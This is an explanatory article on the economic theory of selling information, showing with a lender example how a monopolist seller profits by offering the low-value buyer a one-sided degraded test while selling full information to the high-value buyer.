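# Selling information strategically: distorting the low type's signal to extract rent from the high type

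## What does a seller of information sell, and what is it worth to a buyer?

The economic theory of selling information studies sellers whose data would help someone else make a decision, such as a credit bureau with a borrower's payment history or a research firm with a financial report. Like any seller, they can charge for access, but they can also choose how much each customer learns. The best-known result is that a seller with market power often earns more by giving some customers a deliberately worse report, even though the full report would cost nothing extra to send. Customers who badly need the full report then have less reason to settle for the cheaper one, so the seller can charge them more.

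In 1951 and 1953, David Blackwell showed how to compare sources of information by how useful they are to a decision maker. In the 1970s, economists worked out how a monopolist prices a product line when it cannot tell its customers apart. Dirk Bergemann, Alessandro Bonatti and Alex Smolin combined these two bodies of work into a theory of selling information in 2018. QuantEcon's online lecture *The Design and Price of Information* works through their model with code.

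### A lender's decision

*Markets for Information* (Bergemann and Bonatti, 2018) illustrates the model with a lender deciding whether to grant a loan at the market rate. The lender doesn't know whether the borrower would repay or default, and economists call this unknown fact the state. Suppose the lender earns 1 for a correct decision (lending to a borrower who would repay, or refusing one who would default) and 0 for a wrong one.

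Let p be the probability that the lender attaches to repayment. Lending is correct with probability p and refusing with probability 1 − p. Without help the lender picks the likelier of the two and expects to earn max(p, 1 − p). A lender who knew the state would always decide correctly and earn 1. Full information is therefore worth the difference:

1 − max(p, 1 − p) = min(p, 1 − p)

Without more information, a lender at p = 0.7 would grant the loan and be wrong three times in ten, so it would pay up to 0.3 to learn the truth. A lender at p = 0.2 would refuse the loan and be wrong two times in ten, so it would pay up to 0.2.

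The lender's type is its private belief p. The lender at 0.7 is the high type and the lender at 0.2 is the low type because the first would pay more for information. A lender at 0.9 is more optimistic about the borrower than either but would pay only 0.1, so the labels do not rank optimism. The high type is the one less sure about the borrower. Information is worth most at p = 0.5, where the lender is indifferent between lending and refusing, and nothing at p = 0 or p = 1, where the lender is already sure. Unequal stakes move the peak. If a correct loan earned 3 and a correct refusal earned 1, the lender at p = 0.25 would be indifferent and would pay the most.

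Two lenders looking to buy information about the same borrower can hold different beliefs because each already has its own evidence, as Bergemann and Ottaviani (2021) explain in *Information Markets and Nonmarkets*. Suppose half of all applicants repay, and a lender's own file looks clean for 84 percent of the applicants who will repay and 36 percent of those who will default. By Bayes' rule, a clean file raises the lender's belief that the applicant will repay from 0.5 to 0.7, and a troubled file lowers it to 0.2. The seller knows these percentages but not whether the lender's file is clean or troubled, and this causes all the difficulties that follow.

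### The product

The seller offers a test, which it runs on the borrower after the sale. Such a test is called an experiment, meaning a rule that fixes the probability of each signal in each state. With two states and two signals (a good report and a bad report), a two-by-two table of these probabilities fully describes the test.

| | Good report | Bad report |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower will repay | a | 1 − a |
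| Borrower will default | 1 − b | b |

Each row adds up to 1, and full information is the table with a = b = 1. The off-diagonal entries are the test's two error rates. When a is low, the test often flags sound borrowers as bad, and when b is low, it often passes bad borrowers.

To price such a table, compare two ways of using it. A lender who follows the report, lending after a good one and refusing after a bad one, is correct with probability pa + (1 − p)b. A lender who ignores the report is correct with probability max(p, 1 − p). Nobody has to follow a report, so the value of experiment E to a lender with belief p is

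V(E, p) = max{ pa + (1 − p)b − max(p, 1 − p), 0 }

The formula needs a + b ≥ 1, which only means the labels are the right way round. A report that is always wrong would be perfectly useful to a lender who knew to reverse it, but the formula would give it a value of zero.

A test that is right 90 percent of the time in either state is worth 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2 to the high type and 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 to the low type. If the test is right only 80 percent of the time, the high type still gains 0.1, but the low type gains nothing. A good report still raises the low type's belief from 0.2 to 0.5, but at 0.5 lending is only as good as refusing, so the low type has no reason to stop refusing, which is what it would have done without the test. Information is worth money only where it changes the decision, a point that Bergemann and Bonatti credit to Blackwell.

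### Noisier copies

An obvious way to make a test worse is to add noise. If the seller randomly reverses one in eight reports from the 90 percent test, the result is exactly the 80 percent test. Economists call this a garbling of the original. *Informativeness and Blackwell's theorem* (2026) defines a garbling as a new signal that the owner of the better signal draws from probabilities that depend only on what the better signal showed. In matrix form, E′ = EQ, where E and E′ are the tables of the original and garbled experiments and each row of Q is a list of probabilities. Q does not depend on the state, so the person doing the garbling needs to know nothing about the borrower beyond the first report.

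A garbling can be coarser as well as noisier. An example in QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* fits a three-grade credit report. A borrower who will repay gets the top, middle and bottom grades with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a borrower who will default gets them with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Split the middle grade by a coin toss between "good" and "bad", and the outcome is a two-signal test that is right 75 percent of the time. The losses are easy to work out for the two lenders:

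| Experiment | Worth to the high type (p = 0.7) | Worth to the low type (p = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Right 90% of the time | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Right 80% of the time | 0.10 | 0 |
| Three grades | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Three grades cut to two (right 75% of the time) | 0.05 | 0 |

Both lenders prefer the three-grade report to its two-grade copy. Blackwell's theorem generalises this. If one experiment is a garbling of another, every buyer does at least as well with the original, whatever their beliefs and whatever decision they face. This is because a buyer who owns the original can produce the noisy copy by drawing from Q, then do whatever the owner of the copy would have done. The converse also holds, but is harder to prove. If every decision maker does at least as well with one experiment as with another in every decision problem, the second is a garbling of the first.

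Full information is at the top of this ranking, since anyone who knows the state can generate any other report. Lower down, the ranking is incomplete because in some pairs of experiments neither is a garbling of the other. Buyers may then disagree about which is better, which matters a great deal to the seller.

Garbling also explains why two signals are enough. Suppose a report has twenty grades and the lender it is meant for would lend after twelve of them. The seller can merge those twelve into one signal and the other eight into another. The report is still worth as much to that lender, because the lender makes the same decisions. Merging is a garbling, so the new report can't be worth more than the old one to any other lender. *Selling Information to a Competitor* (2025) uses a version of this step to replace every item on a menu with a recommendation to take one action or the other,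 without reducing the seller's profit.

### The contract

The seller first posts a menu of experiments, each with a price. The lender, who has already seen its own file, then picks one or walks away. If it picks one, the experiment produces a report, and the lender revises its belief and decides on the loan.

The seller commits to the menu in advance and sends reports exactly as promised. Bergemann and Ottaviani recall the old problem that buyers often cannot judge information until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. Commitment solves part of this problem, because a lender can work out what a table of error rates is worth before any report exists. The lender still has to trust that the seller runs the test it described.

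The price may differ from one item to the next, but it cannot depend on the state, the report or what the lender does afterwards. Without this restriction, the seller could offer full information and charge 0.36 after a good report and 0.16 after a bad one. The high type expects a good report with probability 0.7, so it expects to pay 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 0.16 = 0.30. The low type expects to pay 0.2 × 0.36 + 0.8 × 0.16 = 0.20. Under this one contract, each type pays on average exactly what the information is worth to it, so the seller has no reason to degrade the information. Bergemann and Bonatti describe work by Babaioff, Kleinberg and Paes Leme that gives conditions under which pricing by the signal extracts the whole surplus. Some sellers do price this way. For example, a firm that sells lists of sales prospects collects a fee only when its data turn up a match. The flat-price model fits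 the other common product, in which a client names a person and pays the broker to add the data it has on that person.

We have also assumed that the lender buys only one item. *Arbitrage-free Data Pricing* (2026) drops this assumption and lets buyers combine several experiments, or buy the same one repeatedly under different accounts and get a new independent signal each time. A seller might worry about this because the low type could gain from buying two tests. One 80 percent test is worth nothing to the low type, but a pair is worth 0.096 because two good reports would raise its belief from 0.2 to 0.8.

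With one item per buyer and flat prices, the seller faces two kinds of constraint. E_H and t_H denote the experiment and price meant for the high type, whose belief is p_H, and E_L and t_L denote those meant for the low type, whose belief is p_L.

The participation constraints require that each type does no worse by buying than by staying out:

V(E_H, p_H) − t_H ≥ 0 and V(E_L, p_L) − t_L ≥ 0

The incentive constraints require that neither type prefers the item meant for the other:

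V(E_H, p_H) − t_H ≥ V(E_L, p_H) − t_L

V(E_L, p_L) − t_L ≥ V(E_H, p_L) − t_H

Suppose the seller ignores the incentive constraints and offers full information at two prices, 0.3 for the high type and 0.2 for the low type. The high type gains nothing at the first price and 0.1 at the second, so both types pay 0.2. The high type's 0.1 is its information rent, the surplus it keeps only because the seller cannot see its type. The seller could eliminate this rent by charging everyone 0.3, but then the low type would not buy.

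### The same problem with ordinary goods

Sellers of ordinary goods face this trade-off too. *Monopoly and Product Quality* (Mussa and Rosen, 1978) gave it its standard form. In a small version of the model, one low-type buyer values each unit of quality at 2 and one high-type buyer values it at 3. An item of quality q costs q²/2 to make, so the marginal cost of quality is q. If the monopolist could tell the buyers apart, it would sell each the quality at which marginal cost equals marginal value, which is 2 for the low type and 3 for the high type. It would charge each buyer the full value of the item, 4 for the low type and 9 for the high type.

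The monopolist cannot tell the two types apart, and at those prices the high type would buy the cheaper item, which it values at 6, and gain 2. To sell it the better item, the monopolist must leave it the same gain, so it can charge at most 7. If the monopolist lowers the low type's quality slightly below 2, it loses almost nothing on the low type, because near that point the last bit of quality costs about as much as it brings in. But each unit of quality removed reduces the high type's gain from buying the cheaper item by one, so the monopolist can raise the price of the better item by the same amount. Profit is highest when the low type's quality is 1. The low type then pays 2, the high type pays 8 for quality 3, and profit rises from 4.5 to 5.

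The low type gets half the quality it would get from a seller who could see its type, and no surplus. The high type gets undiminished quality and keeps a rent of 1, which is the difference in the two buyers' valuations multiplied by the low type's quality. This rent is positive whenever the low type gets any quality. *£ecture$ on Pri¢ing* (McAfee 2006), a set of lecture notes, derives the same pattern for any two buyers when one always values an extra unit more than the other does. The high type keeps a surplus unless the seller shuts the low type out. The monopolist in this example would shut the low type out if there were two high types for every low type.

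Making a worse car saves money, and that saving is part of the monopolist's gain. Information is different, because a bad copy costs as much to send as a good one. A closer comparison is with the manufacturers in Deneckere and McAfee's *Damaged Goods* (1996), who spoil part of their own output to charge different buyers different prices. The standard example, retold in the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017), is a cheap laser printer that IBM introduced in 1990, which was the expensive model with a few extra chips to slow it down. Deneckere and McAfee also found that such damage can leave the seller and every buyer better off.

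Damaging a product is not always profitable. If quality in the two-buyer example costs nothing to produce up to a limit of 3, the monopolist can sell the top version to both buyers at 6 and collect 12. Cutting the low type's version by one unit would lower that buyer's price by 2 and raise the high type's price by only 1, so the monopolist sells both buyers the full version. McAfee (2007), in *Pricing Damaged Goods*, proved more generally that selling a damaged version is never profitable if it costs the same to make and is worth the same fraction of the full version to every buyer. The damage has to reduce the product's value proportionally more for high-value buyers. For example, a discount air fare that requires a Saturday night away barely affects holidaymakers but is a serious inconvenience for people travelling for work.

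Suppose the full version is worth 9 to the high type and 6 to the low type, as before, and a damaged version is worth 5.5 to the high type and 5 to the low type. The seller can charge 5 for the damaged version and 8.5 for the full one, and collect 13.5 instead of 12. The high type's rent drops from 3 to 0.5.

In *Screening in digital monopolies*, Dall'Ara and Sartori (2026) apply this logic to goods that a seller can copy and degrade at no cost, including ratings and financial reports. Since production costs depend only on the best version, an efficient market would give that version to everyone. Every lender would get full information, whatever its belief, and providing less is socially wasteful even if it raises the seller's profit.

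In McAfee's account, the ideal damage leaves the product worth as much as possible to the low type and no more than that to the high type. The high type then gains nothing by buying the damaged version at the low type's price, so its rent disappears and the seller earns as much as if it could observe each buyer's type. A printer with that property would be hard to build, because a buyer who values a fast printer more than another buyer does usually values a slow one more too. Reports are easier to design this way, because two lenders with different beliefs can want warning of different mistakes.

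## How does a worse signal for the low type raise the price paid by the high type?

Without a test, the low type (p = 0.2) refuses every applicant, so its only mistakes are turning away good borrowers. The high type (p = 0.7) lends to everyone, so its only mistakes are making loans that go bad. The low type would pay for a test that finds good borrowers, and the high type for one that finds bad borrowers. Full information does both, but the seller can also offer a cheaper test that meets most of the low type's need and much less of the high type's. QuantEcon works out Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin's solution for these two beliefs.

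### Designing the low type's test

Suppose the test never clears a borrower who will default, and clears a borrower who will repay with probability x. In the table of error rates, a = x and b = 1. A good report then proves that the borrower will repay, but a bad report is inconclusive, because every borrower who will default gets one and so does a fraction 1 − x of those who will repay.

The low type would have refused everyone anyway, so it gains only when a good report arrives and it makes a loan it would otherwise have missed. It expects that to happen with probability 0.2x, so the test is worth

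V(low) = 0.2x

The high type would have lent to everyone. For this lender a bad report is what changes the decision. It gains when a bad report stops a bad loan, which it expects with probability 0.3, and it loses when a bad report stops a good loan, which it expects with probability 0.7(1 − x). The test is worth

V(high) = 0.3 − 0.7(1 − x) = 0.7x − 0.4

If x is below 4/7, this is negative, so the high type would ignore the report and the test is worth zero to it.

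At x = 1, the test gives full information, which is worth 0.2 to the low type and 0.3 to the high type. Lowering x to 0.9 reduces the test's value by 0.02 for the low type and 0.07 for the high type. The high type loses more because the test misclassifies only good borrowers, and the high type assigns 3.5 times as much probability to a borrower being good as the low type does.

Now add prices. The seller charges the low type 0.2x, everything the test is worth to it. A high type who bought the same test at that price would gain

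(0.7x − 0.4) − 0.2x = 0.5x − 0.4

The seller has to leave the high type at least this much rent, or the high type will buy the cheaper test. At x = 1 the required rent is 0.10, so the seller can charge only 0.20 for full information that is worth 0.30. At x = 0.9 the rent is 0.05 and the price rises to 0.25. At x = 0.8 the cheaper test is worth 0.16 to both lenders and the low type pays 0.16 for it, so the high type would gain nothing by buying it. The required rent is then zero, and the high type pays 0.30 for the same information it would have bought for 0.20 at x = 1.

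| x | Price of the low type's test | High type's rent | Price of full information | Revenue per lender if half are high types | Revenue per lender if a fifth are high types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.215 | 0.194 |
| 0.8 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.230 | 0.188 |
| 0.6 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.156 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 0.060 |

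The seller has no reason to lower x below 0.8. The high type already pays all that full information is worth to it, so weakening the low type's test further would only lower the low type's price. The test can be worth something to the high type, as long as it is worth no more than its price. According to QuantEcon, the test becomes useless to the high type at x = 4/7, where a bad report leaves the high type's belief at exactly 0.5 and so never gives it a reason to stop lending. But the low type would then pay only 0.114, and revenue with equal numbers of each type would drop from 0.230 to 0.207.

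At x = 0.8, three of the four constraints hold with equality. Both participation constraints bind because each lender pays what its product is worth to it. The high type's incentive constraint binds because the high type would gain nothing by switching to the cheaper test. Only the low type's incentive constraint is slack, because paying 0.30 for full information would leave the low type 0.10 worse off.

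The high type gets full information because the low type doesn't want to buy it at the high type's price. A seller damages one buyer's product to stop another buyer from choosing it, so here damaging the high type's information would only lower what the high type pays. *Selling Information to a Competitor* proves the general result by taking any menu that gives the high type less than full information, replacing that item with full information and raising its price. The new price is at least what full information is worth to the low type, so the low type still has no reason to buy it, and the seller earns more.

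It also matters which borrowers the test misjudges. Suppose the seller offered the low type a test that clears every good borrower and catches a bad one with probability 0.95. The low type would again value the test at 0.16, but the high type wants to catch bad borrowers and would value it at 0.285. At a price of 0.16, the high type would gain 0.125 from this test, more than the 0.10 it gained when the seller gave everyone full information. To keep the high type from choosing the less accurate test, the seller would have to cut the price of full information to 0.175.

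At these prices, both lenders are indifferent between buying and not buying, and the theory assumes that an indifferent buyer does what suits the seller. To avoid relying on this assumption, the seller could charge 0.159 and 0.298. Each lender would then strictly prefer the product meant for it, and the seller would lose almost nothing. A mistake about a lender's belief would cost the seller much more. If the belief were 0.71 instead of 0.70, the lender would value full information at 0.29 and the cheaper test at 0.148, so it would buy neither at prices of 0.30 and 0.16.

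### When the distortion pays

Let g be the share of lenders who are high types. Every time the seller lowers x by 0.01, starting from full information, each low type pays 0.002 less and each high type pays 0.005 more. Per unit of x, the distortion costs the seller 0.2(1 − g) and brings in 0.5g. It pays if

0.5g > 0.2(1 − g), or g > 0.2/0.7 ≈ 0.286

Both sides of this comparison stay the same all the way from x = 1 to x = 0.8. If the first step pays, so does every later one until the rent runs out, and if the first step loses money, they all do. So the seller either gives everyone full information at 0.20 or goes straight to x = 0.8. The menu with two products earns

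0.30g + 0.16(1 − g) = 0.16 + 0.14g

per lender, which passes 0.20 at the same share of high types, 2/7.

In the earlier example with clean and troubled files, if half of all applicants repay, 60 percent of lenders have a clean file and a belief of 0.7, so g = 0.6. The menu then earns 0.244 per lender, 22 percent more than selling full information to everyone at 0.20. When the seller and the lenders agree on how often applicants repay, the lenders' beliefs must average to that rate. With beliefs of 0.2 and 0.7, the rate is 0.2 + 0.5g, so the seller distorts the low type's signal only if more than about 34 percent of applicants repay.

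The argument so far has considered only a few kinds of test. QuantEcon checked it numerically by searching 301 values for each of the two error rates in the low type's test to find the combination with the highest revenue. The search included tests that make both kinds of mistake, which turn out to be a poor way to damage information. When high types were 10 or 25 percent of lenders, revenue was highest with full information for everyone. When they were 30, 50 or 90 percent, revenue was highest with x = 0.8 and a test that never cleared a bad borrower.

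In this example, selling only full information at 0.30 is never the seller's best choice, even if high types are very common. Adding the x = 0.8 test to the menu earns the seller 0.16 from each low type without reducing what high types pay.

In Mussa and Rosen's model of product quality, the monopolist always gains by lowering the low type's quality at least a little, because the first small reduction costs it almost nothing. A seller of information loses as much from the first small reduction in the low type's signal quality as from the last, so it gains from worsening the signal only if there are enough high types to make up the loss.

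Information also differs from ordinary goods in that the share of high types determines whether the seller distorts the low type's version, but not by how much. In the earlier example with ordinary goods, the low type's quality was 1 when there was one high type for each low type. It would be 1.5 with one high type for every two low types, and would keep rising towards the efficient level of 2 as high types became rarer. With information, x is 0.8 for every g above 2/7 and 1 for every g below it.

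### Who gains and who loses

Suppose half the lenders are high types. If every lender had full information, the average gain per lender would be 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.25. This is the most the seller and the lenders can share.

| What the seller offers | Seller's revenue | Kept by lenders | Wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full information to everyone at 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0 |
| The menu, at 0.16 and 0.30 | 0.23 | 0 | 0.02 |
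| Full information to high types only, at 0.30 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.10 |

Moving from one price to the menu costs the lenders 0.05, of which the seller gains 0.03 and 0.02 is lost. High types bear the lenders' entire loss, each paying 0.10 more. Low types get no surplus in either case, but they make worse decisions under the menu.

The waste is the good loans that nobody makes. A fifth of the low type's applicants would repay, and the test fails to clear a fifth of those, so the low type wrongly refuses one applicant in 25. This costs 0.04 for each low type, or 0.02 averaged over all lenders. These figures count only the lender's loss because borrowers have no payoff in this model, though a borrower who would have repaid presumably also loses something when refused.

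Whether the menu does harm depends on what the seller would do without it. A seller who could offer only full information would either sell to everyone at 0.20 or sell only to high types at 0.30. It would drop the low types if 0.3g > 0.2, that is, if more than two thirds of lenders were high types. At g = 0.9, it would charge 0.30 and earn 0.27, and low types would get no information. The menu would raise revenue to 0.286 and cut the waste from 0.02 to 0.004 without making any lender worse off. Deneckere and McAfee found similar improvements with damaged physical goods, although here the seller gets the whole gain.

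The effect of banning degraded reports would therefore depend on the share of high types. If it were between 2/7 and 2/3, the seller would respond by selling full information to everyone at 0.20. High types would save 0.10 each, and low types would always decide correctly. If the share were above 2/3, low types would lose the cheap degraded report and high types would save nothing.

### Why the high type keeps no rent

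An ordinary monopolist has to either leave the high type a rent or exclude the low type, but the information seller serves both types and leaves neither a rent. It earns only 0.04 less per low type than it would if it could observe each lender's belief, because it destroys that much value in each low type's test.

With ordinary goods, the high type values every unit of quality more than the low type does, so if the low type breaks even on its own product, the high type would gain from buying that product. The high type's participation constraint therefore holds automatically, and textbook solutions drop it. That reasoning fails if the high type also has a more valuable alternative to buying.

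In the lender example, following the low type's test means refusing every borrower the test does not clear. The low type would refuse them anyway, so it loses nothing. The high type would otherwise lend to everyone, which is right 70 percent of the time. Refusing everyone is right only 30 percent of the time, so the high type starts 0.4 behind before the test clears any borrowers. As x rises from 0 to 1, the borrowers the test clears add 0.7x to the high type's payoff and 0.2x to the low type's. The high type catches up with the low type only when this 0.5x difference reaches 0.4, at x = 0.8. Bergemann and Ottaviani point to the same feature in the formula for the value of an experiment, which subtracts what the buyer could earn without it, an amount that differs by type.

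Economists call this situation countervailing incentives, and it also arises with ordinary goods. Ray (2012), in the lecture notes *Microeconomics 2*, adds outside options to the standard two-type problem and finds five cases, depending on how much better the high type's outside option is than the low type's. If the difference is small, the usual solution still holds. If it is moderate, both participation constraints bind together with the high type's incentive constraint, as they do for the lenders. The seller must leave the high type enough to match its outside option, so it reduces the low type's quantity only until the high type's gain from imitating the low type falls to that amount. In Ray's notation, the low type's quantity is then the difference in outside options divided by the difference in types, which is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the lenders.

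For other beliefs on opposite sides of one half, with the high type valuing full information more, the same reasoning gives

x = (2p_H − 1) / (p_H − p_L)

The seller uses this test if g is above p_L/p_H, and charges p_L·x for it and 1 − p_H for full information. The numerator of x is the high type's head start, which was 0.4 in the example. It shrinks as the high type becomes less sure that lending is right, so the low type's test has to get worse. *Selling Information to a Competitor* sets the high type at 0.6 and the low type at 0.2, which gives x = 0.5 and prices of 0.10 and 0.40. With the high type at 0.51, x would be about 0.06 and the low type would learn almost nothing. At 0.5, the high type gives up nothing by refusing everyone, so any useful test for the low type would leave the high type a rent.

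### When both lenders would lend anyway

If the low type is instead at 0.9 and the high type stays at 0.7, both would lend without a test, so both want to find bad borrowers. Full information is worth 0.1 to the low type and 0.3 to the high type.

The seller can offer the low type a test that clears every good borrower and catches a bad one with probability y. Neither lender ever loses a good loan by following it. The test is worth 0.1y to the low type and 0.3y to the high type, so the high type values it three times as much whatever y is. If the low type pays 0.1y, the high type could gain 0.2y by buying the same test. The rent starts with the first bit of information that the seller gives the low type, instead of starting at 0.8. Revenue per lender is

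0.1y(1 − g) + (0.3 − 0.2y)g = 0.3g + (0.1 − 0.3g)y

Revenue is a straight line in y, so the best choice of y is at one end of its range. If high types make up less than a third of lenders, the seller gives everyone full information at a price of 0.10. If they make up more than a third, it sells full information only to them, at 0.30. With equal numbers of each type, for example, the seller earns 0.15 by selling only to high types and 0.10 by selling to everyone. At exactly a third, every value of y earns 0.10. QuantEcon's plots of revenue against y for several values of g show straight lines and a switch at 1/3.

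Damaging the signal fails here because, as McAfee explains for physical goods, it takes away the same fraction of the product's value for every buyer. To each lender, a test that catches half the bad borrowers is worth half as much as full information, the same as a lottery ticket with a 50 percent chance of full information. Riley and Zeckhauser showed in 1983 that a seller with one item and a buyer of unknown valuation does best to set a firm price, and gains nothing from selling chances at the item. QuantEcon applies that logic to the two lenders who would both lend.

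Putting the errors on the other side, as the seller did for the low type at 0.2, would be worse than not damaging the test at all. A test that catches every bad borrower but wrongly flags 5 percent of the good ones would be worth 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.055 to the low type and 0.3 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.265 to the high type. The low type is surer than the high type that the borrower is good, so false alarms reduce the test's value more for the low type, and the high type's gain from buying the cheap test would rise from 0.20 to 0.21.

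With beliefs of 0.2 and 0.7, refusing a good borrower takes away a larger share of the information's value for the high type than for the low type. At x = 0.8, the low type still gets 80 percent of the value of full information, while the high type gets only 53 percent. If both lenders would make the same decision without the information, the seller has no such difference to exploit, because the high type wants the same information as the low type and values it more.

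The seller therefore needs to know more than how much each buyer would pay for full information. *Selling Information to a Competitor* holds the value of full information fixed and changes only the low type's default action. With the high type at 0.7, the same comparison can be made between a low type at 0.2 and one at 0.8. Both would pay 0.2 for full information, but without any information from the seller, the first would refuse and the second would lend.

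| Share of high types | Low type at 0.2: revenue | Low type at 0.2: wasted | Low type at 0.8: revenue | Low type at 0.8: wasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.230 | 0.020 | 0.200 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.272 | 0.008 | 0.240 | 0.040 |

When there are few high types, the seller sells everyone full information in both markets. When the two types are equally common, it degrades the test only for the low type at 0.2, who would refuse to lend without a test. The low type at 0.8 gets full information until high types exceed two thirds of the market. When 80% of lenders are high types, the low type at 0.8 gets no information, while the low type at 0.2 still gets a test that identifies four out of five good borrowers.

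## Why does the seller build in errors on one side and not random noise?

The x = 0.8 test fails to clear one good borrower in five, which lowers what the low type pays from 0.20 to 0.16. Random errors could lower the price by the same 0.04 if the report were right 96 percent of the time for good and bad borrowers alike. But the high type would value that report at 0.96 − 0.7 = 0.26, so it would gain 0.10 by buying it at the low type's price of 0.16. The high type also gained 0.10 when the seller gave everyone full information, so the seller still couldn't charge the high type more than 0.20 for the full report.

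If half the lenders are high types, the noisy test earns less than no damage at all:

| Low type's product | Its price | Worth to the high type | High type's rent | Price of full information | Revenue per lender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Right 96% of the time for every borrower | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Full report four times in five, otherwise a blank page | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
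| Clears 80% of good borrowers and no bad ones | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

A test that is right with the same probability r in both states is right with probability r whatever the lender believes about the borrower. The low type gains r − 0.8 from it and the high type gains r − 0.7. Lowering r reduces both gains equally, so the difference between them stays at 0.10 until r reaches 0.8, where the low type stops paying for the test. This holds for any share of high types.

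The blank pages in the third row do slightly better than noise because they take a fifth of the value from each lender, and the information is worth more to the high type. If the seller prints "bad" on every blank page, the low type loses nothing further, since it already refuses the loan after a blank page. The high type would have lent after a blank page, but it can no longer tell those pages from real warnings, so its value for the product drops from 0.24 to 0.16 and its rent disappears. This relabelled report is the same as the x = 0.8 test.

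A little algebra covers all these cases. As before, a and b are the test's accuracy on good and bad borrowers. If both lenders would follow the report, then

price of the low type's test = 0.2a + 0.8b − 0.8

high type's rent = 0.1 + 0.5(a − b)

The rent depends only on the difference between a and b, and it disappears when a is 0.2 below b. Many tests have that difference, such as one with a = 0.5 and b = 0.7, but the low type pays more when both numbers are higher. The seller therefore raises them together until b reaches 1 and a reaches 0.8.

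### Tests that lenders rank differently

Adding random noise makes a report worse for every lender, just as lowering quality makes a product worse for every buyer in Mussa and Rosen's model. QuantEcon uses two mirror-image tests to show that reports can also differ in which borrowers they misclassify. The x = 0.8 test clears 80 percent of good borrowers and catches every bad one, so (a, b) = (0.8, 1). The other clears every good borrower and catches 80 percent of bad ones, so (a, b) = (1, 0.8).

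Neither test is a garbling of the other. Under the (0.8, 1) test, a borrower who will repay can get either report, so any report made by altering the originals, randomly or not, could also have come from such a borrower. A bad report from the (1, 0.8) test never does, so the second test can't be produced from the first. Nor can the first be produced from the second, because a borrower who will default can get either report under the (1, 0.8) test but never gets a good one under the (0.8, 1) test. Turning the first table into the second would require a matrix Q whose entries include 1.2 and −0.2, which can't be probabilities.

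Neither test is a garbling of the other, so lenders can disagree about which is better. A lender who follows the (0.8, 1) test errs with probability 0.2p, and one who follows the (1, 0.8) test errs with probability 0.2(1 − p). Lenders with p below one half therefore prefer the first test, and those with p above one half prefer the second.

| Lender's belief p | Worth of the (0.8, 1) test | Worth of the (1, 0.8) test |
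|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 |

A bank that has already approved a loan would prefer the (1, 0.8) test, because a bad report from that test is conclusive. Equifax sells such banks a service that monitors for new negative information before the loan closes.

Such disagreements are common. QuantEcon drew 992 random pairs of two-signal tests and found 318 in which neither test was a garbling of the other. In all 318, which test was better depended on one's beliefs.

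The seller exploits this disagreement. Lenders who put the chance of a good borrower at 1/3 and at 2/3 would both pay 1/3 for full information, so no single price for it could separate them. *Selling Information to a Competitor* points out that they value partial information differently. A test that clears half the good borrowers and no bad ones is worth 1/6 to the lender at 1/3 and nothing to the lender at 2/3. If all lenders ranked tests in the same order, the seller could only vary how much of a single quality to sell.

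Lenders who are reluctant to buy information are at both ends of the scale, some nearly sure of repayment and others nearly sure of default, whereas reluctant buyers of an ordinary good are all at the bottom. Bergemann, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?*, trace this difference to the kink in the buyer's payoff at p = 0.5, where the decision the lender would make without the information changes.

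### What every optimal menu has in common

The lender example has only two types, but Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2018) proved results about the seller's best menu that hold for any number of types. The arguments behind these results are short.

Some optimal menu always includes full information. The argument is much like the one for the high type. Suppose the seller replaces the most expensive item on any menu with full information at the same price. That item's buyers will still buy, and anyone who switches from a cheaper item pays more than before, so revenue can't fall.

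With two states and two decisions, every test on an optimal menu is one-sided, meaning that it makes errors in at most one state. For example, a low-type test that clears 76 percent of good borrowers and catches 96 percent of bad ones is worth 0.12 to both lenders, so the seller can charge the low type 0.12 and the high type 0.30 for full information. The seller can do better by raising both accuracy figures by 0.04, which gives the x = 0.8 test that clears 80 percent of good borrowers and catches all bad ones, and raising the test's price by 0.04. Any lender who follows the report is then right four percentage points more often, whatever its prior belief, so the improvement exactly covers the higher price. A lender who would have ignored the old report gains less than 0.04 from the improvement, so it has no new reason to buy. No lender switches, and the seller earns 0.04 more from every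 low type.

*Selling Information to a Competitor* proves the result by showing that any test with mistakes in both states can be improved in the same way until one kind of mistake is gone. A test's errors therefore have two parts. The part common to both states lowers the test's value by the same amount for every follower and earns the seller nothing. Any remaining errors fall in one state, lower the test's value by different amounts for different lenders, and may be worth keeping. The 96 percent test has only errors of the first kind, so the improvement turns it back into full information at 0.20.

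The result doesn't depend on equal stakes. If a correct loan earned 3 and a correct refusal earned 1, the seller would raise accuracy on good borrowers by a third as much as on bad ones, and every follower would again gain the same amount. *Selling Training Data* (2026), which studies a related market, arrives at a partial product of the same form. Some buyers get an experiment that is right with probability λ in one state and always right in the other.

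With more states, the result depends on how much the buyer loses from each kind of mistake. Suppose a borrower may repay on time, repay late or default, and the lender can offer a standard loan, offer a small loan or refuse. Each kind of borrower has one right decision. If the lender earns something only when it makes the right decision, every item on an optimal menu always gives the correct recommendation for at least one kind of borrower. A report that was right 90, 80 and 70 percent of the time for the three kinds would not be optimal, because the seller could raise the figures to 100, 90 and 80 and charge 0.1 more if each correct decision earns the lender 1.

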